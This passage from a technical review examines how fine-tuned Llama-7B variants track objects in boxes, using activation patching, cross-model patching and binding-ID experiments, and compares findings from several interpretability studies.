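They then added a second requirement, that changing only the operation should not change the answer. Training now selected nine heads, mostly in the middle layers, and one MLP block. This set met the first requirement on 84% of problems and the second on 82%. It also worked for multiplication, which the training examples didn't include.

### What the four groups carry

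In Llama-7B, the object test selected all 40 heads in Group A. The position test selected 5 of the 7 heads in Group B (71%) and 14 of the 20 in Group C (70%). Prakash and colleagues then patched the selected heads on 500 new examples, repeated this with ten different samples, and named the groups after the results:

- Group C, the **Position Detector** heads, works out at the question's letter where in the list the requested box is.
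- Group B, the **Position Transmitter** heads, moves that position to the last token.
- Group A, the **Value Fetcher** heads, uses the position to attend to the right object and copies the object into the output.
- Group D, the **Structure Reader** heads, attends to the segment that describes the requested box.

The evidence for position is the most convincing, because the target in that test is not the correct answer to either prompt. If patching carried over everything about the alternate prompt, the model would output "computer", not "cross". The object test is easier to pass because its target is the alternate prompt's correct answer, so any set of heads that writes the answer will pass, as the late MLP blocks did in LLaMA-13B. The claim that Group A retrieves the object from its token therefore also depends on the attention patterns and on the experiments that blocked attention to that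 token.

"Position" is only a rough description of what Group B transmits. Prakash and colleagues changed the wording of the alternate prompt in eleven ways and measured how often patching the position-carrying heads of Group B still produced the target. These are seven of the results:

| Change to the alternate prompt | Share of target answers |
|---|---|
| Extra words between the object and its box | 0.38 |
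| No commas between segments | 0.38 |
| An unrelated phrase at the start | 0.35 |
| An extra box with an object at the start | 0.25 |
| Three extra boxes named before the relevant segment | 0.20 |
| The relevant object "is not in" the box | 0.18 |
| Letter before object in the relevant segment | 0.16 |

Extra words do little harm, so the heads aren't counting tokens, but an extra box at the start does reduce the share. In the published example, the requested box is fifth in the alternate prompt, but the target is the fourth object in the original, apparently because the added box is left out of the count. A model that counts boxes from the beginning would miss this target. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the model does something like this counting while also tracking how the sentence relates the object to the box. That would explain why "is not in" weakens the effect so much, though the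 effect may also weaken because a question about that box no longer has a correct answer.

Even the best of these shares is only 0.38, so these few heads usually fail to override the original question by themselves.

Much less is known about Group D. None of the three tests produced a clear effect there, so the name "Structure Reader" is based only on where the heads attend. Removing all five heads lowers accuracy from 0.66 to 0.46 in the isolated circuit and from 0.66 to 0.58 in the full Llama-7B, but Prakash and colleagues still call the heads' function a mystery in their slides on the study.

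### The roles after arithmetic training

To see whether training had changed these roles, Prakash and colleagues patched the heads in each fine-tuned model that matched those selected in Llama-7B, again using original and alternate prompts. Each group still responded mainly to the same test as in Llama-7B. The two position groups did about as well in Vicuna-7B and Goat-7B as in Llama-7B, and better in FLoat-7B. The Value Fetcher heads did better in the fine-tuned models, improving by 20% in Goat-7B.

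Some of that improvement is expected, because Goat-7B answers more alternate prompts correctly and its Value Fetcher heads therefore contain the right object more often to begin with. The reported improvement also seems to include Vicuna-7B, which is hardly any better than Llama-7B at the task itself, so a better score on the object test doesn't explain the gain from arithmetic training.

The researchers also trained new masks on the larger circuits they had found in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B:

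| Group and test | Llama-7B | Goat-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, object | 40 of 40 | 56 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| B, position | 5 of 7 | 15 of 28 | 13 of 29 |
| C, position | 14 of 20 | 18 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

Prakash and colleagues conclude that the additional heads have exactly the same function as the original ones. The experiments support the claim that the groups as a whole kept their main roles, but don't establish what each added head does. The masks left out about half of the heads in Groups B and C of the arithmetic models, and those heads may be redundant or may do something else.

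### Copying outputs from the tuned model

If the steps are the same, one or more of them must work better after arithmetic training. Prakash and colleagues looked for the improved step by using cross-model activation patching:

1. Run Goat-7B on a box prompt and save the outputs of the chosen heads at their token positions.
2. Run Llama-7B on the same prompt, replacing the outputs of its heads at the same places with the saved ones.
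3. Let the rest of Llama-7B compute normally with its own weights, and record its answer.
4. Repeat this over many prompts and compare the accuracy with that of the two unmodified models.

They did this for one group at a time in Goat-7B's circuit, patching the 56, 15 and 18 heads in the table above for Groups A, B and C, and all 39 heads for Group D. They then repeated the experiment with FLoat-7B.

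With the Value Fetcher outputs from either arithmetic model, Llama-7B's accuracy rose from 0.66 to about 0.82, matching that model's accuracy. The Position Transmitter outputs also improved accuracy substantially, but by less. Prakash and colleagues report improvements over the base model only for these two groups.

Llama-7B's later layers can use the heads' new outputs, so the models must still encode this information in similar ways. Training could have changed the directions or the scale with which the heads encode it, and the later layers would then have been unable to use the outputs.

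Prakash and colleagues conclude that the Value Fetcher heads in the arithmetic models represent the correct object better and receive better positional information. This fits the results as a description of the outputs, but it does not imply that training improved the Value Fetcher heads themselves.

### An improved output can come from upstream

Copying Group A's outputs from Goat-7B into Llama-7B would raise Llama-7B's accuracy to Goat-7B's level whether arithmetic training had changed only Group A or only the Position Detector heads in Group C. If training had changed only the Position Detector heads, they would send a clearer signal to Group B, which would pass it to Group A. Group A would then attend to the right object more often, even though its weights were the same in both models.

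This is a general problem with activation patching. *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (Nief, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) points out that patching often can't distinguish a component that extracts new information from one that passes on earlier results. The problem is especially serious for Value Fetcher heads because they come at the end of the circuit. Their outputs contain the result of every earlier step, so copying 56 of them comes close to copying the answer.

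The result for Group B is more informative because Llama-7B's accuracy rose when it received Goat-7B's Position Transmitter outputs, even though it still used its own Value Fetcher weights. Some of the gain can therefore come from a better position signal, without any change to the heads that read it. However, Goat-7B's Group B includes five heads that belonged to Group A in Llama-7B. If some of these were among the 15 patched heads, their outputs may have contained the object as well as its position.

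The gain that Group B doesn't explain doesn't necessarily come from new weights in Group A. Group A also receives signals from heads that the experiment didn't change, and it reads keys and values at the object's token, which Goat-7B's earlier layers may have improved. Similarly, Group C may have changed even though no gain from it was reported, because a better signal from Group C might only help if Group B can also read it better.

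Two comparisons are missing:

| | Group A with Llama-7B's inputs | Group A with Goat-7B's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B's weights in Group A | 0.66 (unmodified Llama-7B) | Not reported |
| Goat-7B's weights in Group A | Not reported | About 0.82 (cross-model patching) |

The lower left cell would require copying only Group A's weights from Goat-7B into Llama-7B. If accuracy rose to 0.82, the new weights would be enough to explain the gain. The upper right cell would require running Goat-7B, computing Group A's outputs with Llama-7B's weights, and patching those outputs into Llama-7B. If accuracy again rose to 0.82, better inputs would be enough. If both changes were necessary, neither alone would give the full gain.

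The previous section's test of the original 72 heads suggests that new weights somewhere among them account for some of the improvement. Because the test replaced the weights of all four groups together, it cannot show which group was responsible.

Researchers have since used this kind of weight swap on other tasks. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in a film, then ran the pretrained models with fine-tuned weights at selected tokens only. Using the fine-tuned weights at the first actor's name and the last token recovered almost all of the fine-tuned models' performance, while using them at all the other tokens instead left performance near zero. In Gemma, one of the four, fine-tuned weights at the last token alone put the right actor among the top five predictions 53% of the time. Gemma processed the first actor's name with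 its pretrained weights in those runs, so the fine-tuned weights at the last token must have supplied the fact rather than copied it from an earlier token.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared swapping weights with swapping outputs between a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. They found a direction in the residual stream that represents having an instruction to follow. They then gave the base model either the weights or the output of one component from the trained model, and measured how much of the difference between the two models along this direction was recovered. The evidence pointed to shallow components as the likely source of the change, and to middle-layer heads as places that collect and route the signal. A head can therefore look important in cross-model patching because it collects improvements made in other components.

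Sun and colleagues swap only a head's query and output weights, since some models share keys and values between heads. A test on Goat-7B would need to swap the query, key, value and output matrices, because its training changed all four. Even then, a null result would be ambiguous, because the new weights would receive inputs computed by Llama-7B.

An exploratory forum study of rephrasing compared Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version. Each prompt contained an instruction to replace the adjective in a sentence, for example "quick" with "swift". On average, the logit for "swift" was 1.02 lower than the logit for "quick" in the base model, but 7.37 higher in the tuned model. Head 31 in layer 30 lowers the logit of "quick" in both models, but more strongly after tuning. Copying that head's output from the tuned model into the base model recovered about 0.2 of the difference between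 the models, and no other head recovered more than 0.06.

That head's attention to "quick" rose from 0.37 in the base model to 0.85 in the tuned model. This looks like another existing mechanism that became stronger, but the head is in the second-to-last layer, so a better query from earlier layers could have produced the same increase. The study also patched heads only one at a time, so it doesn't show how much they could recover together.

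### How much evidence does a head's role need?

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether common kinds of evidence justify saying that a head performs a particular computation. The study separates four findings:

- Removing the head damages the task, so the head is necessary for normal performance.
- A simple classifier can read task information from the head's output.
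- Restoring the head's normal output on the same prompt repairs the damage.
- Moving the output to a different prompt makes the model perform the first prompt's computation there.

Quirke tested three instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B) on five types of question, about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times. A control set of factual questions brought the total to 18 combinations of model and question type. In 13 of them, removing five selected heads hurt performance on the intended type clearly more than on any other. Classifiers using the selected heads identified the question type with 0.76 to 0.93 accuracy.

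The full transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations that involved computation. Quirke moved a head's output from, say, a clock-time addition problem into a matched subtraction problem and measured how much more likely the addition answer became. These are some of the heads that passed the first three tests:

| Model and question type | Layer and head | Damage repaired on the same prompt | Change in log-probability of the source answer |
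|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0, 0 | 0.82 | +1.209 |
| Llama, number properties | 0, 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8, 11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | 6, 4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25, 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

Quirke found no clean transfer in any of the tested heads. In Qwen, the addition answer became about 3.4 times as likely, but the log-probability rose even more, by 1.338, when Quirke used a source prompt with the same operation as the target prompt. Other candidate answers also became more likely. The head was carrying over much of the source prompt's context, and nothing specific to addition.

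A failed transfer could also mean that the method isn't sensitive enough. To check this, Quirke inserted a known task signal into Qwen prompts that didn't specify the task, which raised success from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the same signal had no effect. In a small model trained for the purpose, a similar intervention did override the prompt's instruction, but only one of three training runs produced a model with a compact signal to test. Quirke therefore doesn't claim that transferable signals are absent from the larger models.

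This stress test has different implications for each role in the box circuit. The position test already moves outputs between prompts, and simply carrying over the alternate prompt's context or answer would not produce its target. The moved outputs must also override an explicit question about another box. The Position Detector and Position Transmitter roles therefore have the kind of evidence that Quirke's heads lacked, although the low scores with reversed word order suggest that the position signal transfers poorly between different sentence forms.

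The Value Fetcher role is less certain because heads can pass the object test just by moving the answer. Quirke found a head in layer 23 of Qwen that seemed specific to arithmetic, since removing it hurt arithmetic the most. When Quirke checked the model's exact answers, removing the head made about 9% of arithmetic answers wrong, but it did as much damage to another type of question, mostly about clock times. The head was apparently helping to produce answers in general. The attention patterns in the box circuit make a purely general role less likely for Group A, but the object test alone would not rule it out.

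Researchers have described where the Structure Reader heads attend and found evidence that removing them harms performance, but no experiment has yet moved an identified piece of information through them.

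## The same models tested on boxes whose contents change

Prakash and colleagues used boxes whose contents never change to measure the gain from arithmetic training. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Najoung Kim, Sebastian Schuster and Shubham Toshniwal tested Llama-7B and FLoat-7B on the original task, in which the contents do change, and reported almost no gain.

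### How the test works

Each problem describes the contents of seven boxes, numbered 0 to 6, and then lists between 1 and 12 operations. An operation puts objects into a box, removes objects from a box, or moves objects from one box to another. The model has to write out the contents of all seven boxes. The prompt starts with an instruction and two solved examples, the first with no operations and the second with six. The second example works out like this:

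| Box | At the start | Operations on this box | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | car | car out, plane in | plane |
| 1 | cross | none | cross |
| 2 | bag, machine | map in | bag, machine, map |
| 3 | paper, string | paper and string out, coat in | coat |
| 4 | bill | bill out | nothing |
| 5 | apple, cash, glass | none | apple, cash, glass |
| 6 | bottle, map | map out | bottle |

A model that ignored every operation would still get boxes 1 and 5 right, so Kim and colleagues report accuracy separately for each number of operations on a box. They also forced every answer into the required format, because smaller models often broke it or left boxes out. This raised the score of even a large model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 54.95% to 62.13%.

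They compare the models with a random baseline that lists zero to three objects for each box, drawn from the objects the text has mentioned together with that box. This is a demanding baseline because, for an untouched box, the objects it draws from are exactly the box's contents. It gets 41% of untouched boxes right.

### Llama-7B and FLoat-7B

| Operations on the box | Cases | Llama-7B (%) | FLoat-7B (%) | Random baseline (%) |
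|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,303 | 97.93 | 89.33 | 41.06 |
| 1 | 1,410 | 0.71 | 1.56 | 17.85 |
| 2 | 1,083 | 10.53 | 12.37 | 12.70 |
| 3 | 651 | 2.92 | 5.07 | 11.87 |
| 1 or more | 3,709 | 4.34 | 5.85 | 14.06 |
| All | 5,012 | 28.67 | 27.55 | 21.08 |

FLoat-7B got 56 more changed boxes right than Llama-7B but 112 fewer untouched ones, so its overall score was slightly lower. On boxes with at least one operation, both models did much worse than the random baseline.

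Llama-7B seems to copy the opening description and ignore the operations, which I infer from its pattern of scores. A single operation always changes a box's contents, so copying is always wrong there, and Llama-7B got only 10 of 1,410 such boxes right. With two operations, copying is sometimes right because they can cancel out, for example if a coat goes into a box and comes out again, and Llama-7B's score rises to 10.53%.

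If this explanation is right, the test can't show much about the lookup circuit from the previous sections, because better lookup of the original contents doesn't help a model that fails to apply the operations.

### Mathematics, code and assistant training in other models

FLoat-7B is one model trained on one narrow dataset, so Kim and colleagues also compared other models with further-trained versions of them. The table shows their results averaged over all boxes with at least one operation.

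| Added training | First model → second model | Untouched boxes (%) | Changed boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-7B → FLoat-7B | 97.9 → 89.3 | 4.3 → 5.9 |
| Mathematics | Mistral 7B → OpenMathMistral | 96.0 → 90.9 | 28.0 → 19.7 |
| Mathematics | Code Llama 7B → Llemma 7B | 90.9 → 84.7 | 11.2 → 16.4 |
| Mathematics | Code Llama 34B → Llemma 34B | 94.7 → 95.2 | 45.5 → 47.9 |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-Coder 7B → DeepSeek-Math 7B | 97.2 → 98.9 | 38.4 → 41.5 |
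| Code | Llama 2 7B → Code Llama 7B | 65.5 → 90.9 | 5.8 → 11.2 |
| Code | Llama 2 13B → Code Llama 13B | 77.1 → 95.7 | 17.9 → 40.4 |
| Code | Llama 2 70B → Code Llama 70B | 99.0 → 99.4 | 49.2 → 59.4 |
| Code | DeepSeek 7B → DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 71.8 → 97.2 | 6.5 → 38.4 |
| Code | Gemma → CodeGemma | 95.8 → 91.3 | 24.0 → 30.2 |

Code training improved accuracy on changed boxes in all five pairs, with gains of 32 points in DeepSeek and 22 in Llama 2 13B. Mathematics training raised accuracy slightly in four pairs and clearly lowered it in Mistral. Almost all of Llemma 7B's gain came from boxes with exactly one operation.

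Kim and colleagues suggest that code helps because a programmer must track the values of variables, which change as a program runs. Their comparison doesn't test this explanation. It also doesn't show that code is better than mathematics, because the training sets differ in other ways, as they acknowledge.

The code and mathematics models differ most in the amount of training data. The additional code data was about 500 billion tokens for Code Llama and 2 trillion for DeepSeek-Coder, while OpenMathMistral's mathematics dataset is only 1.5 gigabytes of text. DeepSeek-Math had 120 billion tokens of mathematics, which is closer, but it started from a model already trained extensively on code. None of the models had a comparable amount of mathematics training without extensive code training as well.

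The format of the training data is a second confound. FLoat-7B and OpenMathMistral learned from synthetic questions with answers, while Llemma and DeepSeek-Math learned from naturally occurring text. Llemma and DeepSeek-Math had also already trained on code, so the comparison can't separate the effect of format from that of the earlier training.

Assistant training helped the base models, especially small ones. Llama 2 7B's score on changed boxes rose from 5.8% to 24.9% after Meta trained it for chat, although Vicuna-7B's conversation training had made no detectable difference on the static task. The results were mixed for models already trained on code. DeepSeek-Coder fell from 38.4% to 33.7%, while the assistant version of Code Llama 70B had the highest score, 64.9%.

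There appears to be no newer published test of mathematics-trained models on entity tracking. In the most recent study of this ability, *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) tested only base and instruction-tuned models. They replaced the boxes with short stories in which people move objects, and asked where an object ended up. Some of their tests only compared the probabilities of correct and incorrect continuations. On those tests, models with as few as 410 million parameters matched the human participants, who scored 79.3% on a similar forced-choice version. Listing the full contents of seven boxes is much harder, so a model that scores low on it may still be able to follow some changes.

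### Why FLoat-7B improves on one static test and gets worse on the other

The untouched boxes in Kim and colleagues' test closely resemble the task that Prakash and colleagues used, since the opening description contains the answer in both. Yet FLoat-7B scored 16 points higher than Llama-7B on one and almost 9 points lower on the other. Kim and colleagues note that they did not expect the numbers to match, because the 2024 circuit study had modified the task. The prompts differ in several ways:

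| | Prakash and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | "the apple is in Box F" | "Box 0 contains the car" |
| Solved examples | None | Two |
| Box labels | Random letters | The numbers 0 to 6, in order |
| Objects in a box | One | None to three |
| Other text | None | Operations on other boxes |
| Answer | The next token, for one box | A list for each of the seven boxes |

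FLoat-7B showed no large gain on the untouched boxes because Llama-7B already got 97.93% of them right, which left room for an improvement of about two points at most.

Word order is the most likely reason for that high score. The model can copy what followed an earlier "Box 3 contains the", a shortcut that Prakash and colleagues removed by reversing the order. The two tests may therefore depend on different skills, and the heads that arithmetic training improved may matter little when the model can match a phrase. Neither study tested this by running both models on both word orders with everything else the same.

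Word order doesn't explain why FLoat-7B got worse, but the solved examples might. They use the same box numbers as the real problem, so by the time the model has to fill in Box 0, the phrase "Box 0 contains" has already appeared five times, four of them in the examples. The model has to copy from the last one. FLoat-7B was trained on problems without solved examples, which might have made it worse at telling the example boxes from the real ones. Nobody has tested this explanation either.

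The labels could matter because arithmetic training changes how a model processes digits. After a million problems in which a 3 is part of a calculation, the model might treat the 3 in "Box 3" differently. Random letters would avoid this effect, so replacing the numbers with letters in Kim and colleagues' prompt would be enough to test for it. They did not report such a run.

The answer format also gives FLoat-7B more chances to fail. Prakash and colleagues checked one token, but here the model has to list every object in a box and then stop. If a model got each object right 95% of the time, independently, it would get all three objects in a box right only 86% of the time. The forced format prevents malformed answers, but the model can still leave out objects. It is unknown whether FLoat-7B's errors are of this kind.

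Format can have effects this large in other models too. Tang and colleagues gave CodeLlama-13B the same box problems with different prompts. For boxes with one operation, it scored 5.1% when it only had to continue the text, 31.6% with an instruction, and 20.4% with two solved examples that listed all boxes. The 5.1% score was low partly because the model rarely answered "nothing" for an empty box. Excluding empty boxes raised it to 12.6%.

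The test format can reverse the apparent effect of fine-tuning. In Drożdż and Heilbron's experiments, instruction tuning improved the open OLMo 2 models' scores by up to 52.4 points when the models had to write the object's location. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities of possible continuations, the 1-billion-parameter model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0% after the same tuning.

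The loss may also have little to do with arithmetic. OpenMathMistral, Llemma 7B and CodeGemma each lost 4 to 6 points on untouched boxes, so some loss of copying accuracy could be a common side effect of further training. An experiment could separate these explanations by starting with one study's prompt and changing one feature at a time, testing Llama-7B and FLoat-7B at each step.

### What a changed box requires beyond lookup

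CodeLlama-13B seems to work out the contents of a box when asked about it, rather than keeping a full list of the boxes and updating it after every operation. Tang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. For objects mentioned in the text, probes could tell whether an object was in the requested box with almost 90% accuracy, where chance is about 50%. Probes that had to name the box each object was in stayed below 30%.

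Removal is difficult because the model has to ignore something that is still in the text. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B marks the object as removed at the object's token in the "remove" sentence, then suppresses that object in its answer. The mark that affects the answer doesn't depend on which box the sentence names. This causes no errors in the standard test, because there is only one of each object. But if the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove a hat from Box 0, the model may leave the hat out when asked what Box 3 contains.

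They wrote 300 prompts of this kind. CodeLlama-13B wrongly dropped the object in 84% of them, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the mark from the activations brought the object back in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's, so the mark causes many of the errors. When an object left one box and later entered another, the smaller model also wrongly dropped it in 62% of cases, and the larger model in 1%.

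### A circuit for following a swap

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, traced how models handle another kind of change. In their prompts, Boxes R, S and T contain a rabbit, a sock and a toy. The contents of R and S are then swapped, so when the model is asked what is in Box R, the correct answer is "sock".

They distinguish two ways the model could handle a swap. It could rewrite its record of all the boxes as soon as it reads the swap, or it could leave the record alone and use the swap to redirect its search when the question comes. They describe the second option in terms of binding IDs, internal signals that a box shares with its object. Suppose the boxes have IDs 0, 1 and 2. After a swap, a question about either swapped box makes the model look for the other one's ID, while a question about the third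 box still makes it look for that box's own ID.

A question about Box R starts with ID 0. The swap changes it to 1, and the model then retrieves the sock, which is the object with ID 1 in the original description.

Patching supported this second option. Information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the answer, without passing through an updated representation of Box R. Patching activations at the end of the swap sentence had a limited effect, mainly on questions about one box. Patching them at the colon after "Answer" had a stronger effect for all three boxes, which suggests the model applies the swap mostly at that point.

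Oh and Demberg then searched for the responsible heads by path patching in four instruction-tuned models. They used the 2024 box circuit as a guide for naming the groups, but selected the heads afresh:

| Group | Name | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| E | Binding anchor | Adds information about the box to the residual stream |
| D | Swap position transmitter | Carries that information along the swap |
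| C | Position updater | Attends to the box position for the updated binding |
| B | Dereferencer | Uses the updated binding to direct the search |
| A | Answer retriever | Attends to the object and raises its logit |

After pruning, the circuit in Gemma2-9B had 38 of the model's 672 heads. It scored 0.89 with all other heads mean-ablated, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of heads. Oh and Demberg count an answer as correct if the right object has the highest logit among the candidates, so chance would give a score near one third. The circuits in the other three models scored between 0.71 and 0.91. Pruning removed all of Group E in Gemma2-9B, perhaps because earlier processing had already put the binding information into the residual stream.

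To test what the groups do, the researchers copied a group's attention weights, but not its outputs, from another prompt in which the answer was in the first position instead of the second. If a group controls which position the model attends to, the copied weights should direct it to the first object in the original prompt, the rabbit. Group B's weights raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79, and Group A's raised it by 2.17. When Group B's weights came from a control prompt with a different object but the answer in the same position, they raised that object's logit by only 0.26. Group B therefore redirects the model's attention and does not carry over the object from the other prompt.

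The last experiment tested whether Group B finds the object by matching IDs between its queries and keys. Oh and Demberg estimated the direction that separates one ID from another and shifted the queries, the keys or both along it. The table shows the resulting shifts in attention towards the other ID (as a change in the log ratio) and in logits towards the other answer.

| What they shifted | Gemma2-9B, attention | Gemma2-9B, answer | Llama3.1-8B, attention | Llama3.1-8B, answer |
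|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| Queries | 2.66 | 4.25 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Keys | 2.08 | 3.51 | 1.20 | 2.92 |
| Queries and keys | −0.12 | 1.57 | 0.98 | 1.05 |

In Gemma2-9B, shifting the queries multiplied the ratio of attention between the two IDs by about 14. Shifting the keys to match removed that effect, as expected if the head compares queries with keys, but some of the change in the answer remained. In Llama3.1-8B, shifting the queries had no more effect than shifting them in a random direction, and shifting both queries and keys did not cancel the effect of shifting the keys. The explanation that the head matches queries to keys therefore fits Gemma2-9B well and Llama3.1-8B poorly, even though both models can follow the swap.

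This circuit suggests how arithmetic training could improve lookup without improving tracking. Both the static task and the swap task end by retrieving an object from the description, but the swap task also needs heads that redirect the search. If training improved only the retrieval, FLoat-7B would do better on static boxes but still fail after an operation. That would fit its results, but Oh and Demberg did not study Llama-7B or FLoat-7B, or compare any model before and after fine-tuning. They also tested only swaps, while Kim and colleagues tested putting in, removing and moving objects.

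## How models bind attributes to entities

Looking up an object in a box is one case of a more general problem. Suppose a text says that Alice's home is in the capital of France and Bob's is in the capital of Thailand, and then asks which city Bob lives in. A model that had registered only two people and two countries could not answer, because the same text with the countries exchanged mentions exactly the same four things. The model also needs to represent which country goes with which person. This is the binding problem, and the example comes from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*

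The weights can store the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand because it appeared many times in the training data. The fact that Bob lives there is true only in this text, so that pairing has to be in the activations the model computes as it processes the text, rather than in the weights.

### Why the box task is a binding task

The static box task has the same structure, but with seven pairs instead of two. Each box is an entity, and the object in it is its attribute. The box letters are random, so Llama-7B must use the prompt to determine that the apple is in Box W. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) use boxes as one of their two main binding tasks and count the 2024 circuit study as earlier work on binding.

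The rise from 66% to 82% after arithmetic training is therefore also a gain in one form of attribute binding. Some of the gain might have another cause, because a model can fail on a box prompt by naming the wrong object or no object, and accuracy counts both as errors. But Llama-7B also improved when it received only the Position Transmitter outputs from the arithmetic models, which suggests at least part of the gain came from better pairing of objects with boxes.

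### Binding IDs

The binding IDs that Oh and Demberg used to describe swaps come from Feng and Steinhardt, who propose that a model tags both members of a pair with the same ID. Alice and France get ID 0, and Bob and Thailand get ID 1. When the question is about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute that has Bob's ID. They also propose that the tag is a vector, which the model simply adds to its representation of the content:

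$$\Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k).$$

Here $f_E(e)$ represents the entity $e$, $f_A(a)$ represents the attribute $a$, and $k$ numbers the pairs in the order they appear in the text. The model treats the vectors $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ as a pair, but they don't have to be identical.

Their main tests used LLaMA-30B and texts with two people and two countries. In the swap intervention, they ran the model on a second text about other people and countries and copied the activations at one token from that text into the first, while holding the activations at the other names and countries fixed. For example, if the first country in the second text is Italy, copying its activations over those of France should make the model place Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok. The results followed this pattern for both people and countries. The activations at each name or country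 therefore contain its content in a form that can be swapped without disturbing the other pair.

The swap changes the content and leaves the ID alone, because both countries come first in their texts. The mean intervention does the opposite. Feng and Steinhardt took the activations at the second country, subtracted those at the first country, and averaged the difference over 500 samples. The countries vary from text to text, so their content averages out and leaves an estimate of $b_A(1)-b_A(0)$. Adding this vector at France and subtracting it at Thailand should exchange the two IDs:

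| Token | ID before | ID after |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 1 |
| Thailand | 1 | 0 |

Alice's ID now matches Thailand's, so the model should answer "Bangkok" when asked about Alice. The next table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text:

| Intervention | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
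| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the people's IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors at the countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The score compares only the two possible answers, so a model that could no longer match people to cities would score about 0.50. A score near zero means that the model consistently gave the other person's city. Exchanging both sets of IDs restored the original pairing, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the result is not due to general damage.

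Other vectors can also work as IDs. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the model's IDs with combinations of its own ID vectors, it answered accurately as long as the two new IDs were far enough apart. When they were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%. This suggests that fine-tuning could improve binding without adding a mechanism, by moving the IDs further apart or making heads better at distinguishing them. Nobody has checked whether arithmetic training did either in Llama-7B.

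### Do different tasks use the same binding vectors?

If a model used separate binding vectors for each task, better binding in one task would be less likely to help in another. Feng and Steinhardt tested whether models do this, using a task with three people and three countries. They first subtracted the vectors that distinguish the binding IDs, which reduced accuracy to about chance, and then added vectors estimated from a different task.

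| Source of the vectors | What the source task pairs | Accuracy on the capitals task |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | People and countries | 0.88 |
| Parallel | The same, but all people listed before all countries | 0.87 |
| Fruits | People and foods | 0.80 |
| Shapes | Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| Bios | People and one-sentence biographies | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | | 0.31 |
| No vectors added | | 0.30 |

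Chance accuracy is 0.33. The shapes result is the most informative because that task has no people or countries, yet its vectors still restored most of the accuracy. The biographies did poorly, but they are several tokens long, and Feng and Steinhardt had not expected a single-token intervention to work for them.

All these tasks use short, regular sentences and the same instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that the vectors carry over to ordinary prose, let alone to arithmetic. It shows that the tasks share a signal, but not that they share the heads that read it. Feng and Steinhardt suspected that certain heads compare binding IDs, but did not look for them.

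They also found a task that doesn't fit their account. The prompt assigns letters to two options, such as C for "Negative" and A for "Positive", then gives a film review, and the model has to answer with the right letter. LLaMA-30B couldn't do this, so they used Tulu-13B, an instruction-tuned model.

Feng and Steinhardt made a second prompt with the letters swapped and copied activations from it into the first prompt, but only at the end of each option word and at the space after it. The option words and their order are the same in both prompts, so if those activations contained only the word and its ID, copying them would change nothing. Instead, the model's answers switched almost completely. The activations must therefore contain the letter itself, which they call direct binding. Because they changed both the task and the model, it's hard to say which caused the difference.

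### Binding IDs and positions in a list

The position-carrying heads of Llama-7B seem to pass on the requested box's place in the list, but Feng and Steinhardt report that binding doesn't depend on position. They altered the model's position signals so that it processed Alice's activations as if they were at Bob's place in the text, and vice versa. The answers hardly changed. Doing the same with the countries caused a small, gradual shift, which they explain as a general preference for attributes that come later.

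The two findings are compatible because they use "position" in different senses. Feng and Steinhardt changed the apparent token positions after the model had computed the IDs. The signal in Llama-7B is closer to a rank, such as "third box", and extra words in the prompt barely affect it.

Binding IDs also follow rank. If the model assigned them in a random order in each text, averaging over 500 samples would have cancelled them out, and the mean intervention would have failed. The heads in Llama-7B could therefore be carrying a binding ID. One could test this by swapping the IDs of two boxes and checking whether the output of those heads changes accordingly.

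Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, instead distinguish positional heads, whose attention depends only on where the other tokens are, from symbolic heads, whose attention depends only on what those tokens' vectors contain. To measure this, they swap two blocks of the input and check whether the attention stays on the same positions or moves with the content.

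Suppose a head gives one block an average attention weight of 0.3 and another 0.1, and the two blocks then swap places. If the weights at the two places are still 0.3 and 0.1, the head behaves positionally. If they become 0.1 and 0.3, the attention has followed the content and the head behaves symbolically. A head that gives both blocks 0.2 passes both tests, but only because it doesn't prefer either block. Urrutia and colleagues prove more generally that a head can be close to both purely positional and purely symbolic only if its attention is nearly uniform.

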